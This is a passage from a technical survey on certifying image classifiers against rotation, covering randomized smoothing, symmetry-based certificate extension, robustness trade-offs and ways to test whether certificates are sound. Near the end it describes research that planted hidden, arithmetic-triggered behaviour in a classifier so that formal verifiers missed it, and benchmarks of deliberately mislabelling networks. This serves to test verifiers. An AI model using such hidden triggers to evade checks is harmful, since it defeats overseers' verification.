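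The error is only part of the explanation. In the conference version's results, 73% is the share of images the smoothed classifier got right, whether or not the certified radius reached 30°. A quarter of the radii were 12.15° or less, and at least half reached 30°. If these quartiles describe the images behind the 73%, the share certified for the full range was between 37% and 55%.

The corrected version lists accuracy at each radius separately:

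| E | Share of images for which E holds (q_E) | Certified at 0° | Certified at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 97% | 74% | 61% |
| 1.35 | 99% | 64% | 50% |

The conference version also used an E of 1.20, but reported that it held for at least 99% of images. In the corrected version, reaching 99% takes an E of 1.35, which requires more stable votes and lowers the result. The closest match to the old 73% is the 74% at 0°, so most of the apparent drop comes from counting only images certified at 30° and from the larger E. The effect of the error itself is unclear because the underlying network also changed, with its accuracy falling from 84% in the first version to 78% in the second.

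For the 50% result, Fischer and colleagues checked ten random angles per image because covering every attack angle with interval arithmetic took too long on large photographs. Formally, the certificate therefore holds against randomly chosen rotations, not the worst one, although they found similar values of E when they ran the full calculation.

### Covering the path of a rotating picture

*TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, avoids composing rotations altogether. As a picture turns, its pixel values trace a path through the space of all pictures. The method places points along that path, certifies a ball around each one, and proves that the balls cover the whole path:

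1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and turn the original picture to each of them.
2. At each angle, classify many copies with random pixel noise. The vote shares give a radius within which the smoothed classifier's label can't change.
3. Calculate an upper bound M on the distance from any turned picture in the range to the nearest of the N pictures.
4. If the label is the same at all N angles and M is smaller than every radius, the label is the same throughout the range.

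This method's only random perturbation is pixel noise, and it rotates the original image once for each angle. No image is interpolated twice, so E isn't needed. The remaining distance M shrinks as the angles get closer together. If the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and M is 0.2, the leading label needs a share of at least Φ(0.8), or 79%. Doubling the number of angles reduces M to about 0.1 and the required share to 66%. Fischer and colleagues can't reduce E in this way, because interpolating twice changes an image however finely they sample.

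The difficult step is the third, because M has to cover angles between the samples. *TSS* uses a second, finer set of angles, and a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. If two neighbouring fine angles are w apart and the squared distances there are D₁ and D₂, the squared distance anywhere between them is at most

(D₁ + D₂)/2 + L · w/2.

The last term of the paper's formula is L · w, which is looser than necessary but safe. L depends on the image and is large when there is strong contrast far from the centre, where pixels move fastest. Like DeepG's corrected linear bounds, this bound is proven, so only the votes introduce statistical uncertainty.

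The second set of angles adds little computation because the software only rotates the image at those angles and doesn't run the network. One CIFAR-10 setting has 556 angles in the first set and 200 fine angles in each gap. Votes are needed only at the first 556, with up to 10,000 noisy copies at each, rather than at about 111,000 angles. Calculating M takes less than two seconds per image in that setting, and the same M works for any classifier.

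*TSS* also stops sampling early. Once the confidence limit at one angle gives a radius above M, the software moves to the next angle. If any angle fails, it stops processing the image.

### Results for rotation

*TSS* tests its method on 500 images per dataset. The table gives the certified accuracy it reports for that method and others. "Fischer" stands for the version with a separate E for each image.

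| Dataset and range | *TSS* | DeepG | Semantify-NN | Fischer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50° | 97.4% | at most 85.8% (30° only) | at most 92.5% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, 10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | – | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | at most 49.4% | 22% |
| ImageNet, 30° | 30.4% | – | – | 16% (random rotations) |

*TSS* leads in every row, but the methods certify different networks, trained differently. DeepG's figure for digits also understates the method, which later reached 98% at 30° with narrower pieces. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of *TSS* over deterministic proofs looks real but modest for small angles. Certified geometric training reached 63.2% on the full test set, while the 70.6% for *TSS* comes from 500 images and is uncertain by about four points either way. The advantage over DeepG is larger for the wider range, since going from 10° to 30° lowers the *TSS* result by only seven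 points, while DeepG's nearly collapses.

Under the strongest attacks tried, the smoothed classifiers kept 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10° and 37.8% on ImageNet at 30°. These figures are about six and seven percentage points above the certified accuracies, respectively. The images that make up the difference withstood the attacks but were not certified, so the classifiers may be robust on them.

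Under the same attacks, an ordinary ImageNet network trained without any defence kept 37.0% accuracy, almost the same as the smoothed one, so smoothing provided a proof there but hardly any extra resistance to rotation. On CIFAR-10 at 30°, the smoothed network kept 69.4% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell to 21.4%. Smoothing also helped on ImageNet when the attacker could change the brightness by up to 20% as well as rotate the image. In that test, the smoothed network kept 36.8% accuracy and the ordinary one 21.2%. The ordinary networks were trained only on clean images, so part of these gaps may come from training rather than from the vote.

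### GSmooth and newer work

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, address transformations for which nobody has a convenient formula, such as zoom blur. They train a network to imitate the transformation, in the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where θ is the strength of the transformation and F₁, F₂ and H are smaller networks. Random noise on θ is not enough for a proof, so they add a second kind of noise to the sum inside the brackets. The resulting radius resembles the one above but has a divisor M* of at least 1, which grows with the mismatch between the way the imitation responds to a change in θ and the way a composing transformation would. If M* is 2, the radius is half as large.

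Unlike *TSS*, this method needs no new derivation for each transformation. But its proof directly covers only an approximation of the transformation, and extends to the real one only if the approximation is close enough. Hao and colleagues derive an error bound and argue that the error's effect is negligible in practice. Rotation has an exact formula, so there is less reason to approximate it.

The *TSS* figures of 70.6% and 30.4% may still be the best statistical results for their ranges, but few newer smoothing results are comparable. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 measure only resistance to pixel noise. Their improvements could carry over to *TSS* and the method of Fischer and colleagues, because both certify against pixel noise as an inner step.

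Faster certification would help most. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports taking 53 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies, versus 80 seconds with the classical method. At 80 seconds per angle, certifying a range with 100 sampled angles would take more than two hours, which is why *TSS* needs to stop early. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead works on tightening the confidence limits, so that a larger radius can be certified from the same 10,000 samples. None of these gains has been demonstrated for rotation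 yet.

### Accuracy, computing time and confidence

Smoothing can certify a network on full-size ImageNet photographs, where the deterministic verifiers in the previous section stopped at a reduced version of the dataset. The noise has a price in ordinary accuracy, however. An unsmoothed network in the *TSS* experiments classified 74.4% of upright ImageNet pictures correctly. With smoothing, the results depended on the standard deviation of the noise:

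| Pixel noise | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

More noise enlarges the radius for a given vote share, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers the vote shares. An intermediate noise level gives the best certified accuracy, but it reduces clean accuracy by 28 points.

*TSS* takes up to about 100 seconds to certify an image on MNIST, up to 200 on CIFAR-10, and roughly 200 to 2,000 on ImageNet. The nested votes of Fischer and colleagues run the network 125,000 times per ImageNet image, on 2,500 noisy copies at each of 50 angles, which takes about 100 seconds on faster hardware. Certification is mostly a one-time computation for a test set, but the vote itself has to be run for every prediction, even when no certificate is needed.

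The permitted probability of a false certificate, α, is 0.001 in *TSS* and 0.01 in Fischer and colleagues' method. A guarantee over the data distribution can also fail on the 1% or more of pictures for which E may not hold.

The risk of a false certificate in *TSS* doesn't grow with the number of angles tested. If some rotation changes the label, the true ball around the nearest sampled picture must be smaller than M. A false certificate therefore requires the test at that particular angle to go wrong, which has a probability of at most α, whatever happens at the other angles. Checking the confidence limit after every batch of samples gives each test several chances to go wrong, so the limits have to allow for that.

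The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers present certified robustness, describes smoothing as turning the model into a different one, which has the guarantee. If someone certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the underlying network to save time, that network may change its label at any angle.

The theorem describes the true vote shares, which would take infinitely many samples to know. The deployed software counts a finite number, so its answer can differ from the certified one. Near the edge of a certified range, the leading label's share may be barely above one half. If it is 52% and one other label has the remaining 48%, a vote of 101 copies picks the other label about a third of the time. The software can guard against this by taking more samples, or by declining to answer when the vote is too close.

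## Using built-in symmetry to extend a certificate

Certificates get harder to obtain as the range of angles grows, and none of the rotation results above goes beyond 50° in either direction. But if a network has exact C4 symmetry, a verifier only needs to prove an image's label from −45° to 45°, because the symmetry extends that proof to all other angles.

### From 90 degrees to the full circle

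The argument is a short derivation from the rotation formula, not a published result. Write R_θ x for the picture x after software turns it by θ about the centre of the pixel grid, and Q for an exact quarter turn. Then

R_{θ+90°} x = Q(R_θ x).

For example, a turn by 120° gives the same pixels as a turn by 30° followed by an exact quarter turn. This works because only the 30° turn interpolates. Two interpolated turns generally don't give the same pixels as a single turn by the combined angle.

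The nine-pixel image shows why. At 30°, the middle pixel on the right, at (1, 0), takes its value from the point (0.87, −0.5). At 120°, the top middle pixel, at (0, 1), takes its value from

x₀ = sin 120° = 0.87,
y₀ = cos 120° = −0.5,

which is the same point. The two pixels are therefore equally bright, and a quarter turn moves the first to the place of the second. The same holds for every other pixel, because turning its position by 90° cancels the extra 90° in the formula.

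Now suppose that a classifier f gives every picture the same label as its quarter turns, and that a verifier has proved the label "tumour" for R_θ x at every θ from −45° to 45°. Any angle φ is one of these angles plus some number k of quarter turns, so

f(R_φ x) = f(Qᵏ(R_θ x)) = f(R_θ x) = "tumour".

Any other 90° range, such as 0° to 90°, would work equally well. The verifier does a quarter of the work needed for a direct proof for the full circle.

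With D4 symmetry, the certificate also covers mirror images. If the software turns the picture and then flips it, the network ignores the flip. If the software flips first, write M for the flip and use

R_θ(M x) = M(R_{−θ} x).

Turning the mirrored picture counterclockwise gives the mirror image of the original turned clockwise, which the certificate already covers. But the flip doesn't reduce the range of angles that needs checking, because it relates the original at −20° to the mirrored picture at 20°, not to the original at 20°.

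Current methods can certify a range of 45° either way on small images, as the *TSS* result for digits at 50° shows. The extension is more useful for tissue and satellite images, whose labels don't depend on orientation. Deterministic verifiers should also be able to process group-equivariant networks, because a p4 layer is an ordinary convolution with repeated weights.

### What the extension requires

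The derivation depends on how the software rotates pictures as well as on the network:

- The centre of rotation is the exact centre of a square grid.
- Each new pixel depends only on the old picture and the source point. Bilinear and nearest-neighbour interpolation both qualify. A program that rotates by a series of shears may not.
- The border fill also depends only on the picture and the source point. Zeros and fading edges both qualify. For pictures flipped before they are turned, the fill and the interpolation must also treat all four sides alike.
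- Any later crop or mask is itself symmetric under quarter turns, and under flips if the certificate includes them.
- The network is exactly invariant on every picture, which includes meeting the size rule at each subsampling layer.
- The proven gap between the class scores is larger than any rounding difference between a picture and its quarter turn.

For a statistical certificate, the smoothed classifier must have the symmetry too. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, prove that independent, identically distributed pixel noise preserves it, because a quarter turn only rearranges the pixels and leaves the noise distribution unchanged. Smoothing with random rotations also preserves the symmetry if those rotations commute with quarter turns, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. Bilinear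 interpolation meets this condition when the border fill follows the same rule on every side. In both cases the symmetry holds only for the true vote shares, so when the vote is close, finite samples can still give different winners for an image and its turned copy.

### When the network is only nearly symmetric

If the network is not exactly invariant to quarter turns, its label at 30° does not determine its label at 120°. Checking the four quarter turns of the stored picture doesn't establish the label at 120° either, because the picture at 120° is a quarter turn of the picture at 30°, not of the stored one.

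A proven limit on the asymmetry would be enough to extend the certificate. Suppose a quarter turn changes the list of scores by at most ε for every picture in the certified range. By the earlier margin rule, the extension to each further quarter holds if the proven margin is larger than √2 times the limit for that turn. But published equivariance errors can't serve as ε, because they are averages over test images, most of which are not interpolated. The remaining option is to verify all four quarters of the circle separately, which works for any network.

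A test of exact symmetry can give misleading results near the edges of an image. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) reports that a trained nonlinear equivariant network had an error of 0.11 on a quarter-turn check when the comparison excluded a four-pixel border. With a six-pixel border excluded, the error was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Networks without built-in symmetry had errors of 1.5 to 1.8 on similar checks. The border may have mattered so much because the checks included motions of part of an image.

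### The published theorem behind it

Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) prove in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* that if a classifier is invariant under a group and its label is certified on some set of inputs, the label is also certified on the orbit of every input in that set. Given the equation for R_{θ+90°}, applying this result to the pictures from −45° to 45°, with C4 as the group, extends the certificate to the full circle.

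Schuchardt and Günnemann do not apply their work this way, and they list the invariances of planar images among those they have not covered. A brief literature search found no paper that certifies an image classifier over the full circle this way, though one may exist. The closest recent work in subject is *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026), which certifies a network that predicts how far a digit has been turned. Its certificate uses the variance and slope of the network's output to bound the effect of pixel noise.

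### Small changes to invariant models

Schuchardt and Günnemann assume that a model is invariant to rotation and use their theorem to determine how much this protects it against other, arbitrary changes to the input. Their examples are point clouds, which are lists of coordinates like those a laser scanner produces. Rotating a point cloud means multiplying its coordinates by a matrix, so rotation by any angle is exact and needs no interpolation.

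The basic smoothing theorem certifies a label for all changes Δ to the coordinates with length ‖Δ‖ below r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and p is the share of votes for the label. If the model is invariant to shifts or rotations, the certificate also covers every shifted or rotated copy of these inputs. For shifts, this means the certificate holds whenever Δ is shorter than r after subtracting the average movement.

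Suppose two points on a line move from 0 and 1 to 5 and 6.1. The change (5, 5.1) has length 7.14. Subtracting the average movement of 5.05 leaves (−0.05, 0.05), which has length 0.07. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, r is 0.13, so the ordinary certificate fails and the one that uses invariance succeeds.

For rotations, the method rotates the changed cloud to match the original as closely as possible, then measures the distance between them. Schuchardt and Günnemann call both versions orbit-based certificates. They prove that the certificate for shifts is the best possible given only p and the invariance, but that the one for rotations can be improved.

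The improvement comes from a more realistic worst case. Ordinary smoothing has to allow for a classifier that separates the labels with a flat boundary, but no rotation-invariant classifier has such a boundary if its vote is divided. The worst invariant classifier compares a noisy cloud Z with the original X and the changed cloud X′ over all rotations at once. It uses the average

β_X(Z) = average over all rotations R of exp(⟨RZ, X⟩ / σ²),

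where ⟨RZ, X⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. The classifier gives the original label wherever β_{X′}(Z)/β_X(Z) is below a threshold, chosen so that the label's share around X is exactly p. If this worst classifier still gives the label more than half the time around X′, every invariant classifier with that p does too.

In two dimensions, the calculation needs only samples from a four-dimensional normal distribution. Computing a confidence bound from 100,000 samples takes 0.59 seconds and doesn't require running the network.

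The tighter certificate helps most when the noise is much larger than the cloud. When an attacker enlarges a cloud of length 0.01, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, it covers changes up to 0.73, compared with 0.4 for the orbit-based certificate. Real clouds were much larger than the noise that left accuracy above 50%. Their average length was 10.67 for digits stored as points and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional object models.

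In the main experiment, Schuchardt and Günnemann added a random change of length 0.1 to each test cloud and then turned it by up to 10°, with σ = 0.1. With the certificate that doesn't use invariance, the share of samples that were correct and certified fell almost to zero at 2°. For the digits, this is because turning a cloud of length 10.67 by 2° moves it by 0.37, but with 10,000 votes and their α of 0.001, r can't exceed 0.32 even if the vote is unanimous. With either invariance-aware certificate, the share stayed almost constant up to 10°. The tighter one certified no samples that the orbit-based one missed.

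The certificates rely on the model already being invariant to rotation, which they don't prove, and protect against small additional changes. For a C4-invariant image classifier, the same reasoning extends a pixel-noise certificate of radius r to all pictures within r of the original rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. It covers a 30° rotation only if the rotated picture is within r of one of those four.

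Schuchardt and colleagues later extended the approach to outputs that should turn with the input. They measure the change in the output after undoing the rotation, so a network that outlines tumours doesn't count as fragile just because its outline turns with the slide. They prove that, for an exactly equivariant model, a certificate against small input changes also covers those changes combined with a rotation. They tested the method on networks that predict the forces on a molecule's atoms. For small shifts of the atoms, the average proven limit on the change in the predicted forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the networks' average error.

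### Does equivariance itself make a network more robust?

The methods above use symmetry to extend certificates obtained by other means. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin et al., 2025) makes the stronger claim that equivariant layers also tighten certified bounds against small pixel changes. The claim is based on CLEVER, a score equal to the margin between two classes divided by the steepest slope of that margin near the picture. If the margin is 2 and the slope is never above 4, no change with a length below 0.5 can alter the label.

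Their main theorem concerns the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every pixel. For a margin function m and an exact quarter turn Q, it implies

‖∇m(Qx)‖ = ‖∇m(x)‖.

This is correct for an invariant classifier, because turning the picture only rearranges the slopes. But it shows only that the slopes are equally steep along an orbit, and they can still be very steep. For example, a classifier could compute sin(1000b), where b is the picture's average brightness, and choose its label by the sign. It would be invariant under D4, but its label would flip whenever b changed by about 0.003.

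The proof then treats the slope at the picture as the steepest slope in a neighbourhood of its orbit. That doesn't follow, because symmetry doesn't constrain how the slope changes between a picture and its noisy neighbours. A second theorem separates changes along the orbit from changes that leave it, and concludes that the network remains sensitive to the latter. But the orbit under C4 is at most four isolated pictures, so every small pixel change leaves it.

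CLEVER scores would not be proofs in any case, because the method estimates the steepest slope statistically, from gradients at sampled points. If the steepest sampled slope is 4 but a slope of 10 lies between the samples, the true safe distance in the example could be as small as 0.2. DeepG's lines have the same weakness before DeepG corrects them. Wang and colleagues use CLEVER only in their theory, and in their experiments they report accuracy under attack.

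The attack results on CIFAR-10 are favourable. The table compares a ten-layer p4 network with an ordinary network trained on attacked pictures (adversarial training). The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in repeated small steps. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary, adversarial training | p4, no adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
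| 0.01 | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.02 | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.8% |

Networks rarely come this close without adversarial training, and a stronger attack might lower this one's figures. Results were mixed on CIFAR-10C, which contains pictures degraded by fog, blur and other corruptions. With changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the ordinary network averaged 7.3%. One design with a rotation-equivariant branch reached 13.6%, but the other three symmetric designs scored about 3%. The abstract nevertheless describes the improvement as consistent. The best design also contains an ordinary branch, so it isn't equivariant as a whole and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

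*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tested three kinds of rotation-equivariant network and found them less vulnerable to geometric attacks, which move or distort a picture instead of adding noise.

### A trade-off with pixel noise

Other studies find a trade-off between invariance and robustness to pixel noise. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (*Can we have it all?*, 2021) trained ordinary and group-equivariant networks on random rotations, widening the range step by step from 0° to 180°. As the range widened, the networks' predictions changed less often under rotation but more often under PGD attacks. Conversely, as adversarial training used larger pixel changes, predictions changed more often under rotations and shifts.

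These results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because Kamath and colleagues varied the training of a given design rather than comparing designs. Kamath and colleagues also note that under exact invariance, an attack's highest possible success rate is the same on rotated pictures as on the originals. Like the gradient theorem, this shows only that the rates are equal, so they could still be high.

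One proof of a trade-off uses an artificial dataset with two classes. One strong feature matches the class with probability p. Many weak features each carry a little information, and a rotation moves them around. In the *Supplementary Material*, an attacker can change each feature by up to 4/√d, where d is the number of weak features, which is enough to give all the weak features the average values of the other class.

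Suppose p is 0.9 and a classifier is right on 99% of rotated inputs. The theorem then limits its accuracy under attack to 89%, but the same reasoning supports a much lower limit. To reach 99%, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least 90% of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. An attacker can make the cases where the strong feature is right look just like these, so the classifier then gets at most 9% of all inputs right.

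The proof doesn't show that invariance causes the weakness, because a classifier that uses only the strong feature is exactly invariant and has 90% accuracy with or without the attack. It gives up the last 9 points of accuracy. Kamath and colleagues themselves suggest reading their result as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on varied data.

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which invariance does matter. Each of the two classes contains one picture, either a white dot on grey or a black dot on grey. A linear classifier that ignores circular shifts, in which pixels leaving one side re-enter on the other, can use only the average brightness to tell them apart.

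For a 28 × 28 picture with grey as 0 and the dots as 1 and −1 in the same place, an unrestricted linear classifier tolerates any change shorter than 1. The shift-invariant one tolerates only 1/28, or about 0.04, because small changes to all 784 pixels add up. For C4, the dot's orbit has only four positions, and a linear classifier can still tolerate 0.5. A nonlinear classifier that picks the nearest dot picture, in any position, is also shift-invariant and tolerates 0.71. The severe loss of robustness therefore comes from combining a large group with a linear boundary. Singla and colleagues prove that very wide networks learn a linear boundary in simple cases like this one. They also report lower robustness in realistic shift-invariant networks, but they did not study rotation.

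Schuchardt and Günnemann object that two earlier studies of the trade-off trained models on transformed data and did not test models that are invariant by design. They add that their own certificates measure a model's robustness and are not meant to resolve the trade-off.

Training can reduce the trade-off between robustness to transformations and robustness to adversarial noise. Kamath and colleagues found that training for one and then the other fails, because the network loses the first while it learns the second. They got better results by adding adversarial noise to randomly transformed images during training and gradually increasing the difficulty of both the transformations and the noise. Balunović and colleagues' digit networks also did best when training combined shifted copies of the images with adversarial noise.

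## Testing whether a claimed certificate is sound

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct. The software may contain an error, as in the first version of the 2020 smoothing results. The method may skip some angles, or the computer may round numbers differently when the classifier is in use. The proof may also cover a different kind of rotation from the one in the images the classifier receives. Anyone who relies on a certificate can check for each of these problems, starting with the test that takes the least effort.

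### Searching for a counterexample

One wrong label at any angle from −30° to 30° refutes a certificate that the label is correct throughout that range. A tester can search for such an angle without knowing the proof, just by rotating the picture and running the classifier.

*Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) presented an early search program. It starts at the unchanged image, works outwards over a grid of transformations, and stops at the first one that changes the label. Its rotations were 9° apart, so it could miss failures between them.

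Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared three searches over rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture:

- Grid search tries 31 angles, 2° apart, with each of 25 shifts.
- Worst-of-ten tries ten random combinations and keeps the most damaging one.
- Gradient search starts at a random combination and follows the slope of the loss for 200 steps.

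An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.6% of the unchanged pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.7% under gradient search, 20.1% under ten random tries and 2.8% under grid search. Gradient search missed many errors because the loss has many small peaks and the search stops at a nearby one. Ten random tries would have exposed a false claim of 50% certified accuracy for this network, but gradient search would not have.

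The table gives Engstrom and colleagues' results for rotation alone. The classifiers in the last column were trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture.

| Dataset | Upright | One random angle | Worst of 31 angles | Worst of 31, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% | 61.1% |

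The accuracy that remains after a search for failures is an upper limit on certified accuracy, because a picture with a known failure cannot have a valid certificate. No sound method could certify more than 24.7% of these pictures for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network over the full 60° range. This limit applies only to certificates for the same network, pictures and transformations as the search.

Comparing the results picture by picture is better than comparing the totals. Suppose a verifier certifies 70 of 100 pictures and a search leaves 75 unbroken. The totals look consistent, but if the search broke any of the 70 certified pictures, the verifier has issued a false certificate.

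The angles that fool a classifier often lie in separate clusters, so checking the two ends of the range is not enough. A sensible search over rotations tests angles perhaps 0.1° apart (601 runs for a 60° range), then takes smaller steps around the angles where the correct class has the smallest lead. Finer grids may not find much more. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts gave only slightly lower accuracy than a coarser one.

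With randomized smoothing, the search for a counterexample has to query the smoothed classifier's majority vote, not the underlying network. The guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, so an occasional false certificate does not prove an error, but a rate clearly above what that confidence allows does.

A search can also fail because the counterexample is hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on such cases, using 26 networks trained to give wrong answers on 206 chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks everywhere else. A verifier that claims a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. The yearly competition for verifiers has since adopted the set, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that any claimed proof on it probably indicates a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition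 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a version that includes a residual network, the same type as ResNet-18. For a similar test of rotation, one could train a network to mislabel a picture within a narrow band of angles, then ask the verifier to certify a range that contains the band.

### Checking that the method covers every angle

Some tools report a search result as verification, although a search tries only finitely many angles. GeoRobust, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), shows what to check for.

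GeoRobust searches for the transformation with the lowest margin, here meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative margin means a wrong label. For rotation alone, it works as follows:

1. Run the network at the middle of the range.
2. Divide the range into thirds and run the network at the middle of the two outer thirds.
3. Choose the intervals most likely to contain the minimum, which are those with a low margin at the middle or plenty of unexplored width.
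4. Divide these into thirds in the same way, and repeat until the budget runs out.

To estimate how low the margin could be, GeoRobust takes the lowest margin found and subtracts the steepest slope seen so far, multiplied by half the width of that interval. Here is an example with made-up margins for a range from −9° to 9°:

```
angle      −6°     0°      6°
margin     1.8     2.0     1.4
```

The steepest slope is (2.0 − 1.4)/6 = 0.1 per degree. The interval from 3° to 9° has the lowest margin, 1.4, and extends 3° to either side of its midpoint, so the estimate is 1.4 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.1. Since this is above zero, GeoRobust would report the picture as verified.

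Now suppose the margin drops to −0.5 in a dip one degree wide around −2°. The estimate fails because the dip is steeper than any slope between the tested angles and also lies outside the interval that the estimate covers. More queries make such a miss less likely but don't rule it out. CLEVER scores have a similar weakness because they also rely on slopes at sampled points.

The paper does prove that the search converges. If the margin never changes faster than some limit K, measured over a range rescaled to width 1, then after T rounds the lowest margin found is within

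K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

of the true minimum, where n is the number of parameters being varied. For rotation, n is 1. If K were 40, the gap after 200 rounds would be below 0.2, and every picture with a lowest margin above 0.2 would have a proof. But the theorem needs the true K, which GeoRobust does not compute. Wang and colleagues assume that the network has such a limit and note that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

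A proven upper limit on the slope would make the method sound, even if it isn't the smallest possible limit. With equal intervals of width w and a proven limit L, the label is certain if the margin at every midpoint exceeds L · w/2. DeepG corrects its lines in the same way, but for pixels instead of scores. For a large network, the limits one can prove are usually too loose to be useful.

On rotation alone, GeoRobust was in effect a grid search. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, its settings allowed at most 3⁵ = 243 points, and it made 244 queries on average. Over a 60° range, that is about one angle every quarter of a degree. Its "verified" accuracy equalled that of a separate grid search in all five comparisons. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, both gave 74.8%. *TSS* certified 70.6% for the same rotations, but the two figures probably describe different classifiers, because GeoRobust seems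 to have queried the network without smoothing. It took 0.72 seconds per image, which is too fast for a smoothed vote at every angle.

The paper also tests 18 ImageNet classifiers on rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and rescaling of up to 10%, all combined. The table shows some of the results.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the search | Reported as verified |
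|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Swin (transformer) | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT (transformer) | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The results in the middle column hold even if the slope estimate is wrong, because each failure is a wrong label that anyone can reproduce. Across the 18 classifiers, the search lowered accuracy by 20 to 54 percentage points. The last column is much weaker evidence, because GeoRobust made only about 1,400 queries per image over four parameters, roughly as many as a grid with six values per parameter.

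Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust and that extra depth helps more than extra width. The large BEiT supports the first claim. However, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 score almost the same after the search, even though ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50. Among these three, depth shows a benefit only in the estimated column.

Running a program for longer can sometimes reveal that its bound is unproven. GeoRobust's estimate changes whenever the search finds a steeper slope, so more computation can lower it, whereas a proven lower bound stays valid however long the program runs. A 2025 method uses Hölder optimisation, which generalises this kind of search. Cohen and colleagues, who developed Super-DeepG, list that method under "unsound methods".

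### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the terms can change the sum. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two 0.004s first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

Suppose a network is exactly invariant on paper and a half turn merely reverses the order in which it adds three numbers for each class:

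```
          upright                         after a half turn
ship      1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 = 1.00     0.004 + 0.004 + 1.00 = 1.01
plane     0.004 + 0.003 + 1.00 = 1.01     1.00 + 0.003 + 0.004 = 1.00
label     plane                           ship
```

The exact sums are 1.008 for the ship and 1.007 for the plane in both orientations. Rounding error is large enough to reverse their order, so the label changes.

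Most networks use single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 is still 16,777,216. Because of this rounding, a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Rotating the image can change that order, and so can the way a graphics processor splits long sums into parts, which can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of images processed together). The same image can therefore get slightly different scores on two machines.

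Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can defeat a verifier. They darkened images until the verifier could only just prove that small pixel changes would not alter the label. They then took the permitted image closest to being misclassified and randomly altered its pixels by less than a millionth until rounding changed the label. They found such failures for several standard implementations of convolution. The certificates covered pixel changes, but a certificate for rotation also relies on a margin that may be close to zero.

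Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish a verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic from one that is sound for the network as it runs. They prove that the bounds from interval arithmetic can contain the exact result but exclude a result that the deployed network produces when it adds numbers in a different order.

To demonstrate this, they planted hidden behaviour in a digit classifier that only certain orders or precisions of arithmetic would trigger. With the same software and graphics processor, one version classified 98.11% of digits correctly in batches of ten but 0.11% one at a time. Every verifier they tested, including DeepPoly (which DeepG uses) and two relatives of CROWN (which Super-DeepG uses), missed some of the planted behaviour. An ordinary network has no such trigger, so rounding should change its label only when two scores are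 nearly tied.

A margin test guards against this. Suppose rounding can change any score by at most η on the machine in use. The leading score may come out too low by η and its rival too high by η, so the label is safe if

proven margin > 2η.

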